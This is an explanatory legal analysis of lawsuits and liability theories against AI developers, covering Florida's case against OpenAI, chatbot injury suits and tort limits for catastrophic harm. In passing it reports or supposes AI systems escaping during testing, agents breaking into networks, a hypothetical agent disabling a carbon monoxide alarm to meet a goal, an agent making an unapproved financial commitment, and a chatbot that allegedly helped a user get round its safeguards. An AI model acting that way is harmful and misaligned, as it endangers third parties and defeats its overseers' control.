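Altman is a defendant on every count except fraudulent misrepresentation. Under the FTC Act, courts can hold an executive liable for a company's deception if the executive took part in it or had authority to control it. If the government seeks money, it must also show that the executive knew or should have known about the deception. Florida aims to meet a similar standard by alleging that Altman chose which ChatGPT features went into production and overruled the safety staff.

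One part of the complaint covers Altman's career, including accusations that he lied to colleagues at earlier companies and to the OpenAI board that fired him in 2023. A judge may give this little weight, because lying to directors is not the same as deceiving customers. Two episodes are more relevant because they concern safety reviews. In December 2022, Altman allegedly assured the board that a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4 when it had not approved all of them. In 2023, he allegedly told OpenAI's president that, according to legal advice, a model needed no safety review. The general counsel replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". If customers were also told that such reviews always took place, these episodes would help show that Altman knew this was untrue.

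### OpenAI's reply and the detour through federal court

OpenAI responded in June by expressing sympathy for bereaved families. It said it had "industry leading protections and policies" and had built safety for minors directly into its products (NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*). These are also safety claims that an enforcer could check.

The case then spent most of the summer in federal court while the parties argued over where it should be heard, and it returned to state court in September. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reported that the federal judge found that the court had no jurisdiction over state consumer claims based on a violation of federal law. The judge also rejected complete preemption, a rule that treats some state claims as federal ones because Congress has taken over the field. Florida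 had prepared for the jurisdiction dispute by disclaiming any federal claim in its complaint, although the complaint cites the federal children's privacy law as evidence of unfairness.

Florida's consumer statute does not apply to claims for personal injury or death, which gives OpenAI another defense. The state can reply that it is seeking penalties and an injunction under that statute, and is not suing on behalf of the dead. If a judge disagrees, the state would have to use much of its most shocking evidence to support the negligence and product liability counts instead.

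### The request to stop development

On September 28, 2026, Florida asked for a temporary injunction that would go well beyond the requests in its June complaint. In the complaint, the state had asked the court in general terms to stop OpenAI's unlawful practices, and its only detailed request concerned data from children under 13. The injunction would stop OpenAI from developing its "reckless, unacceptably risky product" without "third-party approved safety guardrails", as quoted in Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026). According to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*, the requested order would also cover Altman.

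The rest of the request is closer to ordinary consumer law. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida wants to bar minors in the state from ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from misrepresenting the product's safety, reliability and accuracy. Florida also objects to ChatGPT's use of the first person and to the way it prolongs conversations.

The evidence about loss of control had changed since June. Florida cited the attack on Hugging Face, another on the RubyGems coding service, attempted hacks of US government websites, and an OpenAI agent's access to Australia's Medicare statistics portal. It also quoted Paul Christiano, who wrote when he joined OpenAI's board that there was "a meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

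Florida argued that OpenAI had practically consented. The company's essay "An Alien Mind" and an open letter from 1,300 AI industry employees had called for enforced slowdowns if necessary. The motion described the developers as asking the government "to tie them to the mast", and Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, invited Altman to join the request. The argument is good rhetoric but weaker legally, because a company can sensibly want a limit on all developers and still oppose one that stops it while its rivals continue.

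The consumer statute is also an awkward basis for an order about development. It regulates "trade or commerce", which it defines as advertising, soliciting, providing, offering or distributing something of value. Training a model inside a laboratory is none of these. Florida could answer that training is part of the service OpenAI provides because, as the complaint alleges, OpenAI trains on its customers' conversations by default. That argument is stronger for training on Floridians' data than for a new model that OpenAI has not offered to anyone. Florida also relied on public nuisance, calling OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man".

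The order would also need to be specific. Florida's court rules require an injunction to describe what it forbids in reasonable detail, and "third-party approved" doesn't identify the third party or the standard. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory with poor data security, because the order required a reasonable security program without specifying what that involved. Florida could avoid that problem by naming an evaluator, listing the tests and setting a threshold for each one, but it would then be asking a county judge to write something close to a licensing rule for frontier models.

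According to Slashdot, OpenAI had already paused model training to build more safeguards when Florida filed. It resumed on October 1. A company usually can't defeat an injunction by voluntarily stopping the challenged conduct, since it can start again, but a pause makes an emergency order look less urgent.

Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists both the lawsuit and the motion as under deliberation. There seems to be no public report of a ruling or of a formal response by OpenAI to the motion. More than two months after it was made, the request for a temporary injunction had apparently not changed anything OpenAI was doing.

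### Consumer orders that reached inside a company

Florida's request has some precedent, because the FTC has used consumer law to control product development before. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy order. The new order required it to review the privacy risks of each new product before launch and to accept regular checks by an independent assessor. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo storage company that had misled users about facial recognition, delete the models it had built with their photos.

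Both were settlements, so no judge had to decide whether the law allowed such terms after a trial. Each order matched its violation. Everalbum had to delete the models because it had made them from the photos at issue. If Florida proves that OpenAI lied about testing, the matching remedy is an order to run the tests it advertises, perhaps with an outside auditor to confirm that it runs them. A ban on developing models would be much harder to connect to a false advertisement.

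### Other states and the FTC

By mid-October 2026, eight states had sued. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, centered her case on deception, as the title of her office's announcement shows: *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*. The announcement concerns what OpenAI told people about the safety of ChatGPT, and Florida's deception count concerns similar statements. In November, California took a different approach, suing mainly under public nuisance and computer-access law.

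A case about ChatGPT's safety for its users can succeed without any finding about catastrophic risk. Florida's June complaint focuses far more on children than on catastrophe. Children appear in all four consumer counts, while extinction comes up mainly in Altman's past remarks and as one of the risks in the design defect count. A win on the consumer counts could force OpenAI to check users' ages and change its advertising without affecting how it contains a model during testing. Wider dangers became central to the case only with the September motion.

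At the end of September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Its earlier inquiries were narrower. In 2023 it asked OpenAI about data security and ChatGPT's false statements about real people. In 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they protected children who used chatbots as companions. Neither inquiry seems to have led to a case against OpenAI.

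To bring a consumer protection case over a model's escape, the FTC would have to connect the escape either to a claim the developer had made or to an injury that meets the unfairness test. But the agency can demand documents without first winning such a case. It could ask each developer for a list of escapes during testing, compare the lists with what the companies had published, and look for gaps in reporting that recur across the industry.

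### Counting violations

Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a violation is willful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Uthmeier said the penalties could reach "billions of dollars". Whether that is realistic depends on how the judge counts violations.

Suppose Pellworth's 100,000 subscribers all live in Florida. Its web page contains two false statements, one about testing for biological weapons and one about testing for resistance to shutdown, and stays up for 60 days.

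| What counts as one violation | Number of violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each false statement | 2 | $20,000 |
| Each day the page is up | 60 | $600,000 |
| Each subscriber | 100,000 | $1 billion |
| Each subscriber on each day | 6 million | $60 billion |

Pellworth's conduct is the same in every row. The smallest figure is less than a decent safety test costs, and the largest would bankrupt the company. Florida says that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, so counting by user would quickly bring Uthmeier's total into the billions.

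California courts have ruled on how to count violations. In 1973 the state's Supreme Court held that the state should count the people who heard a false sales pitch rather than the separate lies in it. In a later case over pelvic mesh implants, a judge found about 275,000 violations by Johnson & Johnson, mostly by counting marketing materials and other communications. The judge set the penalty at $1,250 each, half the maximum, for a total of $344 million. In 2022 an appeals court cut this to $302 million because the state had not proved what salespeople told doctors. These decisions don't bind a Florida judge, but they suggest that an enforcer needs evidence of who received the claim. Pellworth would argue that most subscribers never opened its safety page.

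The table shows ceilings, and a judge can go far below them. The Constitution's ban on excessive fines also makes the bottom row unrealistic.

Once the FTC has a final order against a company, federal law counts each day of continuing disobedience as a separate violation, with a penalty of up to $53,088 in 2025. A full year would cost about $19 million, which a company worth hundreds of billions could treat as a minor expense. Facebook's $5 billion payment shows that the agency can get far more when it has other ways to count violations, or when the company badly wants to settle.

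### Promising less

Vague promises are hard to enforce. No test result could prove that "Safety is core to our mission" is false, even if it were. Florida tries to solve this problem by pairing the slogan with specific facts, such as the one-week evaluation of GPT-4o. This can work where the facts contradict what a reasonable customer would take the slogan to mean. A customer might infer from it that OpenAI tests its products, but probably not that it tests them for any particular number of weeks.

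A developer that fears such suits can also promise less. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI relaxed a safeguard under that clause and said so, an enforcer would have trouble arguing that the original promise was false. Pellworth could protect itself even more easily by changing "will test" to "may test".

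Deception law could discourage developers from making the specific, checkable promises that outsiders find most useful, because a developer that makes no promises can't be held liable for breaking them. Competition limits this effect, since business customers ask for commitments and may leave a company with no safety policy for one that has a policy. California's SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but it is an AI-specific law, passed partly because general law had let companies choose whether to do so.

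### Unfairness without a promise

Attorneys general can reply that unfairness doesn't require a promise. In the best old example, International Harvester sold gasoline tractors that could spray burning fuel when someone loosened the cap on a hot tank, and the company knew that this had injured people and caused at least one death. In 1984 the FTC decided that the company's silence was unfair, though not deceptive, because farmers could not avoid a danger they didn't know about and a warning would have cost little. A developer that knows its agents sometimes break into other computers, and doesn't tell customers, is in a similar position.

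The FTC has also gone beyond warnings, and in 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition without reasonable safeguards. It alleged that, as a result, staff followed or accused shoppers whom the system had wrongly matched to suspected shoplifters. Rite Aid settled and accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. The unfairness claim was based on how the company had tested and monitored the system.

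These cases help enforcers argue that the law protects people who never bought the AI product. Rite Aid's shoppers were customers of the pharmacy and had no dealings with the facial recognition system's makers. In 2019 the FTC went further and alleged unfairness against Retina-X, which sold apps for secretly monitoring someone else's phone. The buyers got what they wanted, but the people they spied on were injured. An enforcer could make the same argument on behalf of a hospital if a customer's AI agent attacked its network. Retina-X settled, however, so the case doesn't show whether a court would accept the argument.

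The requirement that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury is probably the easiest of the test's three parts to meet in an AI case. Someone who loses power because an escaped model has attacked the grid could not have prevented it by choosing a different chatbot. Weighing the injury against the benefits is much harder. In International Harvester, the company had decades of accident reports and a cheap fix, so the FTC could compare the injuries with the cost of a warning letter. A judge considering a halt to model development would have to compare the value of a service that millions of people use with a disaster that has not happened and whose probability experts dispute.

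Enforcers will therefore do best with narrow demands. If Pellworth's outside test would take a week and cost $2 million, a state could argue that skipping it created a serious risk for almost no benefit. The state could cite past escapes to show that the risk was not speculative, and Pellworth would have to explain why its customers needed the model a week earlier. To stop the company's training altogether, a state would have to show that the danger outweighed all the next model's potential benefits.

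## Product liability and negligence suits over injuries

People injured after using a chatbot, and the families of people who died, usually sue under injury law. They do not have to be customers or shareholders, and courts hearing their suits can examine how a company designed, tested and released a model. By December 2026, OpenAI alone faced more than 70 such suits in California.

### Defects, warnings and carelessness

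A product has a design defect if its design makes every unit unreasonably dangerous. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. A jury can easily apply that test to a ladder that folds under someone's weight. It is harder to apply to a chatbot, because the public has had only a few years to form expectations and developers constantly warn that chatbots make mistakes.

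Most American courts instead use a risk-utility test, in which juries weigh a product's risks against its usefulness and consider what a safer version would have cost. California lets plaintiffs use either test. Once a plaintiff there shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. This helps people who sue AI developers, because the developers hold most of the test data.

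A company can also be liable for failing to warn users about a danger they would not recognize. Sharkey points out that this duty continues after the sale, so a developer cannot test a model once and then ignore what users report. The maker of a component can be liable too, which matters to a developer whose model runs inside another company's app.

In a negligence suit, the plaintiff must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Strict liability can apply to a defective product even if its maker was careful.

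Strict liability covers products but not services such as legal advice or accounting, so developers would rather have courts treat a chatbot as a service. Strict liability is still similar to negligence, because weighing a product's risks against its benefits is much like asking whether the company was careful. But in California, the burden of proof doesn't shift to the developer in a negligence claim. Juries there can also treat a later safety improvement as evidence of a defect in a strict liability case, but generally not as evidence of negligence.

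### A claim against Pellworth

Suppose a landlord lets an AI agent from Pellworth run the boiler in an apartment building and tells it to save fuel. A carbon monoxide alarm keeps shutting the boiler down, so the agent disables the alarm. A tenant who has never used the agent spends a month in the hospital.

The tenant must first show that Pellworth owed her a duty of care. That should be easy, because anyone selling software that controls boilers can foresee injuries to residents. She doesn't need a contract with Pellworth. Sharkey traces this rule to *MacPherson v. Buick*, an early twentieth-century case that opened the way for even a pedestrian to sue the maker of a defective car.

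Next she has to prove a defect. Pellworth's records show that the agent disabled a safety device in 12 of 1,000 test runs. Engineers had proposed making it ask permission first, which would have cost $300,000. If 10,000 buildings use the agent and one in 1,000 has a poisoning each year, at $500,000 per poisoning, the existing design does $5 million of harm a year. Because the fix would have cost much less than that, a jury would probably find the design defective. The same records would support a negligence claim, because Pellworth knew about the problem and released the agent anyway.

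She must also show causation. If the alarm's battery was already dead, disabling it made no difference and her claim fails. Pellworth might blame the landlord for ignoring an instruction not to connect alarms to the agent. That would probably reduce Pellworth's share of the damages, but it wouldn't excuse Pellworth if the company could have foreseen the landlord's mistake.

Finally, she needs damage, such as hospital bills, lost wages and pain. If nobody had fallen ill, she would have no claim.

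### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that his breakdown was closely tied to a sexual and romantic relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, in federal court that October. She also sued its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired the founders.

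In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. She held that Character.AI was a product "so far as plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Claims about ideas or expressions within the app did not qualify. Garcia's complaints that the app lacked age checks and a way to block indecent content were about the app itself, so they could go forward. Conway also let Garcia pursue Google, partly on the theory that it had supplied a component.

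Conway's distinction between design and expression works well for a missing age check but not for a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users. That tendency comes from training, so it looks like a design decision, but it appears only in what the chatbot writes. If courts treat it as design, product liability will cover how developers train their models. If they treat it as expression, plaintiffs may have to base their claims on warnings, age checks and other features around the model.

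Other judges have disagreed about whether software is a product. In 2023 a Los Angeles judge ruled that social media platforms were not products, but let young users sue for negligence. In a tentative ruling in *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), a San Diego judge allowed a product liability claim over the Uber app, though at that stage she had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. None of these trial-court rulings binds other judges.

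An appeal in Garcia's case might have produced a binding rule, but Character Technologies and Google settled with her and several other families in January 2026 on undisclosed terms.

### Raine and the coordinated cases

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their son's death. They argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). They later added an allegation that OpenAI had loosened its rules on conversations about self-harm in the year before he died.

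OpenAI replied that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. A jury could see those referrals as evidence of care, or as evidence that the software had repeatedly detected the danger and continued the conversation anyway.

Seven more suits followed on November 6, 2025, four of them over deaths. The plaintiffs said OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative", as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). The design defects they allege include a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike displays of empathy, and techniques for prolonging conversations.

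The people who died in the first eight cases, including Raine's, were 16 to 48 years old, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In four of the eight, the plaintiffs also claim negligence per se, which treats breaking a safety law as carelessness. Their lawyers cite California's laws against encouraging suicide and against involuntary manslaughter.

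Causation is probably the hardest thing for the families to prove. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the link between a defendant's carelessness and a death, though with exceptions. OpenAI can also point to earlier illness or other troubles in the person's life. But the families have an unusual advantage because the chat logs record much of what the person wrote and how the software responded.

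A plaintiff claiming failure to warn must also offer evidence that a warning would have changed what someone did. Charbel Habib, a Lebanese engineer, sued OpenAI over the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias, who had first used ChatGPT for schoolwork. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) quotes him as saying, "If my son knew that there was a risk, he wouldn't have touched it." A jury might believe him, but OpenAI could argue that teenagers often ignore warnings.

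In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve cases from several California counties so that they could share evidence and get consistent rulings. In the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), he noted that OpenAI supported the request, while the Raines, who had sued before the other families, and a bank suing for another victim's estate opposed it. He paused all twelve cases until a coordination judge took over.

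By December 2026, 33 coordinated cases were before Judge Ethan Schulman. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. More than 15 months after the Raines sued, the cases do not seem to have a trial date, a settlement or a ruling on that argument.

### Tumbler Ridge and people who never used ChatGPT

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, one lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT had validated his belief that she was spying on him. The bank that opposed coordination represents her estate. Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court, where a judge let the case proceed in April 2026.

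The suits over the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, concern liability to third parties on a much larger scale. On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at a school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence, but she opened another. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that survivors, families, the school district and the provincial government had brought 41 suits in California by November.

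The plaintiffs mainly argue that OpenAI should have told the police. They allege that two employees who reviewed the account thought Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says it concluded that the threat did not meet its threshold for a report. Altman later wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

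An apology doesn't create a legal duty, and people and companies generally have no duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime. California's best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff* (1976), which required psychotherapists to protect people threatened by their patients. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT served as a kind of therapist for some users. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. California's statute on therapists also requires a threat against a reasonably identifiable victim, so the comparison may depend partly on whether Van Rootselaar wrote such a threat.

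The plaintiffs have a stronger argument if ChatGPT helped her. The Guardian (2026) reported that their suits allege it induced her to carry out the attack. *Mother Jones* reported that the chatbot advised her on improving an ammunition device and on getting around its own safeguards. If that is true, OpenAI's own product contributed to the danger, and the company did more than fail to report a stranger's plans. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that the attack would not have happened, or would have been less deadly, without that help.

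British Columbia sued in California in September 2026. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history with the province, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026). Premier David Eby had already accused the company of walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

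OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records were. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, quotes the company's claim that the province's interest "far outweighs" California's. That claim is harder to defend because the province itself has chosen to sue in California. The individual plaintiffs answered that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that under British Columbia's rules some families could recover little more than funeral costs.

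In November OpenAI asked Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley to dismiss all the cases. It argued that it had no duty to warn and that chatbot conversations have the same free-speech protection as books and video games. No ruling on the motion appears to be public.

On December 3, however, Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the chat logs secret. She ordered their release on December 8, except for conversations about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The province had asked for the logs and not received them, but the lawsuits will make most of them public before any judge has decided whether OpenAI owed the victims anything.

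A ruling for the plaintiffs would matter beyond shootings, because the victims of a cyberattack or a biological weapon probably wouldn't be users of the model that helped cause it. But a duty that depends on what a company knows could discourage developers from reviewing suspicious conversations, since a developer that finds threats may become liable for ignoring them, while one that never looks can say it knew nothing. A court could reduce that effect by asking what a reasonably careful developer would have looked for. It would also have to consider the privacy of the many people who write violent fiction or vent their anger without planning to hurt anyone.

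### Changes after the lawsuits

Both companies introduced protections after families sued, but they were also under pressure from regulators, legislators and the press.

| Date | Change | Recent lawsuit | Other plausible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI adds crisis-line messages and stricter content limits for minors | Garcia's, the same week | Press coverage of Sewell's death |
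| December 2024 | Character.AI introduces a separate model for teenagers | Two Texas families', the same week | An investigation by Texas's attorney general |
| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | The Raines', a month earlier | An FTC inquiry and a Senate hearing |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for minors | Several families', in September | The FTC inquiry and a new California law on companion chatbots |
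| January 2026 | OpenAI begins estimating users' ages | The seven suits filed in November | Regulatory pressure and plans to offer adult content |

Timing is the best evidence that lawsuits mattered. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI announced that it would add parental controls. But companies usually develop such features over months, so the lawsuit may have hastened an existing plan. When Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for minors, it cited news reports and questions from regulators. It had a reason not to credit the lawsuits, since that could have looked like an admission, but regulators had in fact asked it questions.

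In February 2026, shortly after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had also changed its criteria for contacting the police. The California suits were filed later, so they can't have caused that change, although fear of lawsuits may have contributed.

In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and would use it to plan threats. Within about a week, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order only stopped it from lifting the suspension. Still, the case shows that an injury suit can produce a fast injunction when the danger involves one identifiable person.

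### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, nine months after settling with the families. It planned to sell, license or dispose of substantially all its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The lawsuits may have contributed to the bankruptcy by costing the company money and discouraging investors. The company had also lost its founders to Google in 2024, closed its main feature to minors, and faced much larger competitors. It isn't publicly clear how much each factor mattered.

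A bankruptcy filing automatically halts lawsuits against the company. People with unpaid injury claims usually become unsecured creditors, who are paid only after secured lenders and bankruptcy costs. The one disclosed bid, for the consumer app and its user data, was $10 million. If $4 million of that reached unsecured creditors with $80 million in valid claims, they would get five cents on the dollar. Injured people may do better by pursuing the company's insurance or a solvent co-defendant such as Google.

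The data for sale included chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some users had discussed self-harm or eating disorders with chatbots posing as therapists. In November, 42 attorneys general objected to the sale, partly because the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honor requests to delete data. The company had promised in its policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", as quoted in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). It argued that the policy allowed the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

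The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was formed one day before Character.AI chose it. Judge Brendan Shannon approved its offer as the opening bid on condition that the company reveal who was behind it. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

At the end of October, Shannon encouraged the company to consider a privacy ombudsman but did not require one. According to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general, reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), the court later ordered an ombudsman to review any sale of user data. The ombudsman advises the court but cannot veto a sale. The auction was due on December 1, and no result seems to be public.

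The AI models and training data were also for sale. Jones (2026) argued in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that the court should pause the sale until it knew how the company had built the models and whether the company had any right to the data. Shannon has to weigh such concerns against the creditors' interest in selling assets before they lose value.

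The same conflict would be more serious if a frontier developer went bankrupt. If a large verdict ruined Pellworth, its most valuable asset might be the model that had injured people. A bankruptcy judge could put conditions on the model's sale, but bankruptcy exists mainly to pay creditors, and the highest bidder might be less careful than Pellworth.

### The European Union's new rules

American courts are still arguing about whether software is a product. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive says that it is, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. Member states had until December 9, 2026, to write it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. Older products stay under the previous rules, but a substantial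 update can make an older product count as new.

A product is defective under the directive if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's ability to learn or acquire new features after release. A claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness, and can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to most private property and data. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence once the claim looks plausible, and can presume a defect if the developer refuses. It can also presume a defect or causation if technical complexity makes that excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

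These presumptions could help a family that cannot explain why a model behaved as it did. But developers can still escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A developer might use this defense if a model behaved safely in every available test but dangerously afterwards. Member states can restrict the defense for some products.

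The directive does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have set common rules on evidence and causation and made it easier to prove fault in claims over harm from AI. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and later did so. Claims based on a developer's carelessness therefore remain mostly under each country's own law.

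## Tort law and harm too large to compensate

Tort law, which includes negligence and product liability, lets injured people sue for damages. Its main weakness is that the threat of damages makes a developer careful only up to the amount it can pay, and the most feared AI accidents could cost far more than any developer owns.

### The price of a precaution

*United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) concerned a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor in 1944 and sank while the man responsible for it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand assessed carelessness using three quantities: the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P), and the loss if the accident happens (L). Under the Hand formula, a company is careless if it skips a precaution when B is less than P times L.

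Juries rarely hear the Hand formula, but they consider much the same factors. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) says reasonable care depends on the foreseeable risks, the severity of the potential harm, and the burden of adequate safeguards. Pellworth would be negligent under the formula because it skipped a $300,000 fix to its boiler agent, whose design did $5 million of harm a year. If Pellworth had expected to pay for all of that harm, it would have made the fix without being ordered to.

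The law professor Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability is a better fit for AI than a tax. A government can tax carbon because it can roughly estimate the damage from each ton. It can't easily estimate the damage from one laboratory's decision to skip a test, but an AI accident should often be traceable to a particular system and the company that built it.

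### When the loss is larger than the company

Suppose a developer worth $500 billion is considering a release with a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the developer can't pay more than it owns, so its expected payment is 0.1% of $500 billion, or $0.5 billion. Spending $2 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk would therefore save the developer only $0.5 billion in expected liability, even though it would prevent $10 billion in expected harm.

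Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof because it cannot pay all the damages it would owe, and the unpaid part does not deter it. The $500 billion figure also overstates what a developer could pay, because much of its market value would disappear in the disaster. Even Anthropic, worth $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares, could not come close to paying for $10 trillion in harm. In the worst cases nobody could sue, because the catastrophe would have killed everyone or destroyed the courts.

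This arithmetic counts only the money lost in bankruptcy. Managers would also lose their jobs and reputations, so they may be more careful than it predicts. But a company that already expects ruin may be less careful. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warns that a developer awaiting an enormous verdict might "gamble for resurrection" by taking even bigger risks, since only a huge success could save it.

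### What negligence law already covers

RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, starts from the point that developers already owe a duty of reasonable care, even if no legislature passes an AI liability law. The duty covers developing, storing and testing a model as well as releasing it. A developer that skips the safety practices of leading companies is more likely to lose in court. Engineers and advocates can therefore raise the legal standard by publishing better practices and persuading companies to adopt them.

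Negligence law covers more of AI development than product liability does, because product liability applies only when someone sells or distributes a product. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that protects a model so poorly that an insider steals it and uses it to kill people. Product liability would not apply, because the developer never distributed the model, but negligence law would. The same is true if a model used only inside the company escapes and damages someone else's network.

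Many catastrophes would also involve a crime by someone other than the developer. Most American courts will hold a company liable for carelessly enabling a crime it could reasonably have foreseen, according to the RAND primer, but some require the crime to have been especially foreseeable. In 2008 the Florida Supreme Court recognized a duty to guard anthrax against theft by someone who might kill with it. That is a good precedent for a stolen model that can help design a pathogen. But courts have also ruled that car dealers don't have to check whether customers have a valid license. A general-purpose model has some of the danger of anthrax and many of the ordinary uses of a car, so judges could reasonably disagree about which precedent to follow.

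### What plaintiffs cannot easily prove

A plaintiff usually has to identify something the developer should have done differently. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his main article, Weil argues that under current law, not building the model doesn't count as a reasonable precaution. If nobody knows how to make a system safe, a developer that took every known precaution could cause a disaster and owe no compensation.

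Ramakrishnan disagrees. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defense that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behavior, though developers have argued that they took reasonable care. Ramakrishnan is probably right that a jury could find that releasing a model was careless in itself. The drug case is much less helpful for challenging a decision to train a model, because it concerned a product on the market.

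Causation is also hard to prove. If a developer skipped a test, the plaintiff has to prove that the test would have found the problem and that the developer would then have acted on it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that many laboratories disclose too little about their testing for outsiders to establish who is liable. Proof is harder still if the developer lets anyone download the model, because a hacker's victims may never learn which model the hacker used. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can keep a log of its use.

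AI agents complicate causation because they choose many of their own steps. *Acting with AI* (Yao 2026) describes a user who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot at Davos. While he slept, the agent committed him to a 24,000 Swiss franc sponsorship. Neither the user nor the developer had chosen that step or could easily have predicted it. Some scholars answer that a developer only has to foresee the general kind of failure. California's AB 316 stops defendants from escaping liability just by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

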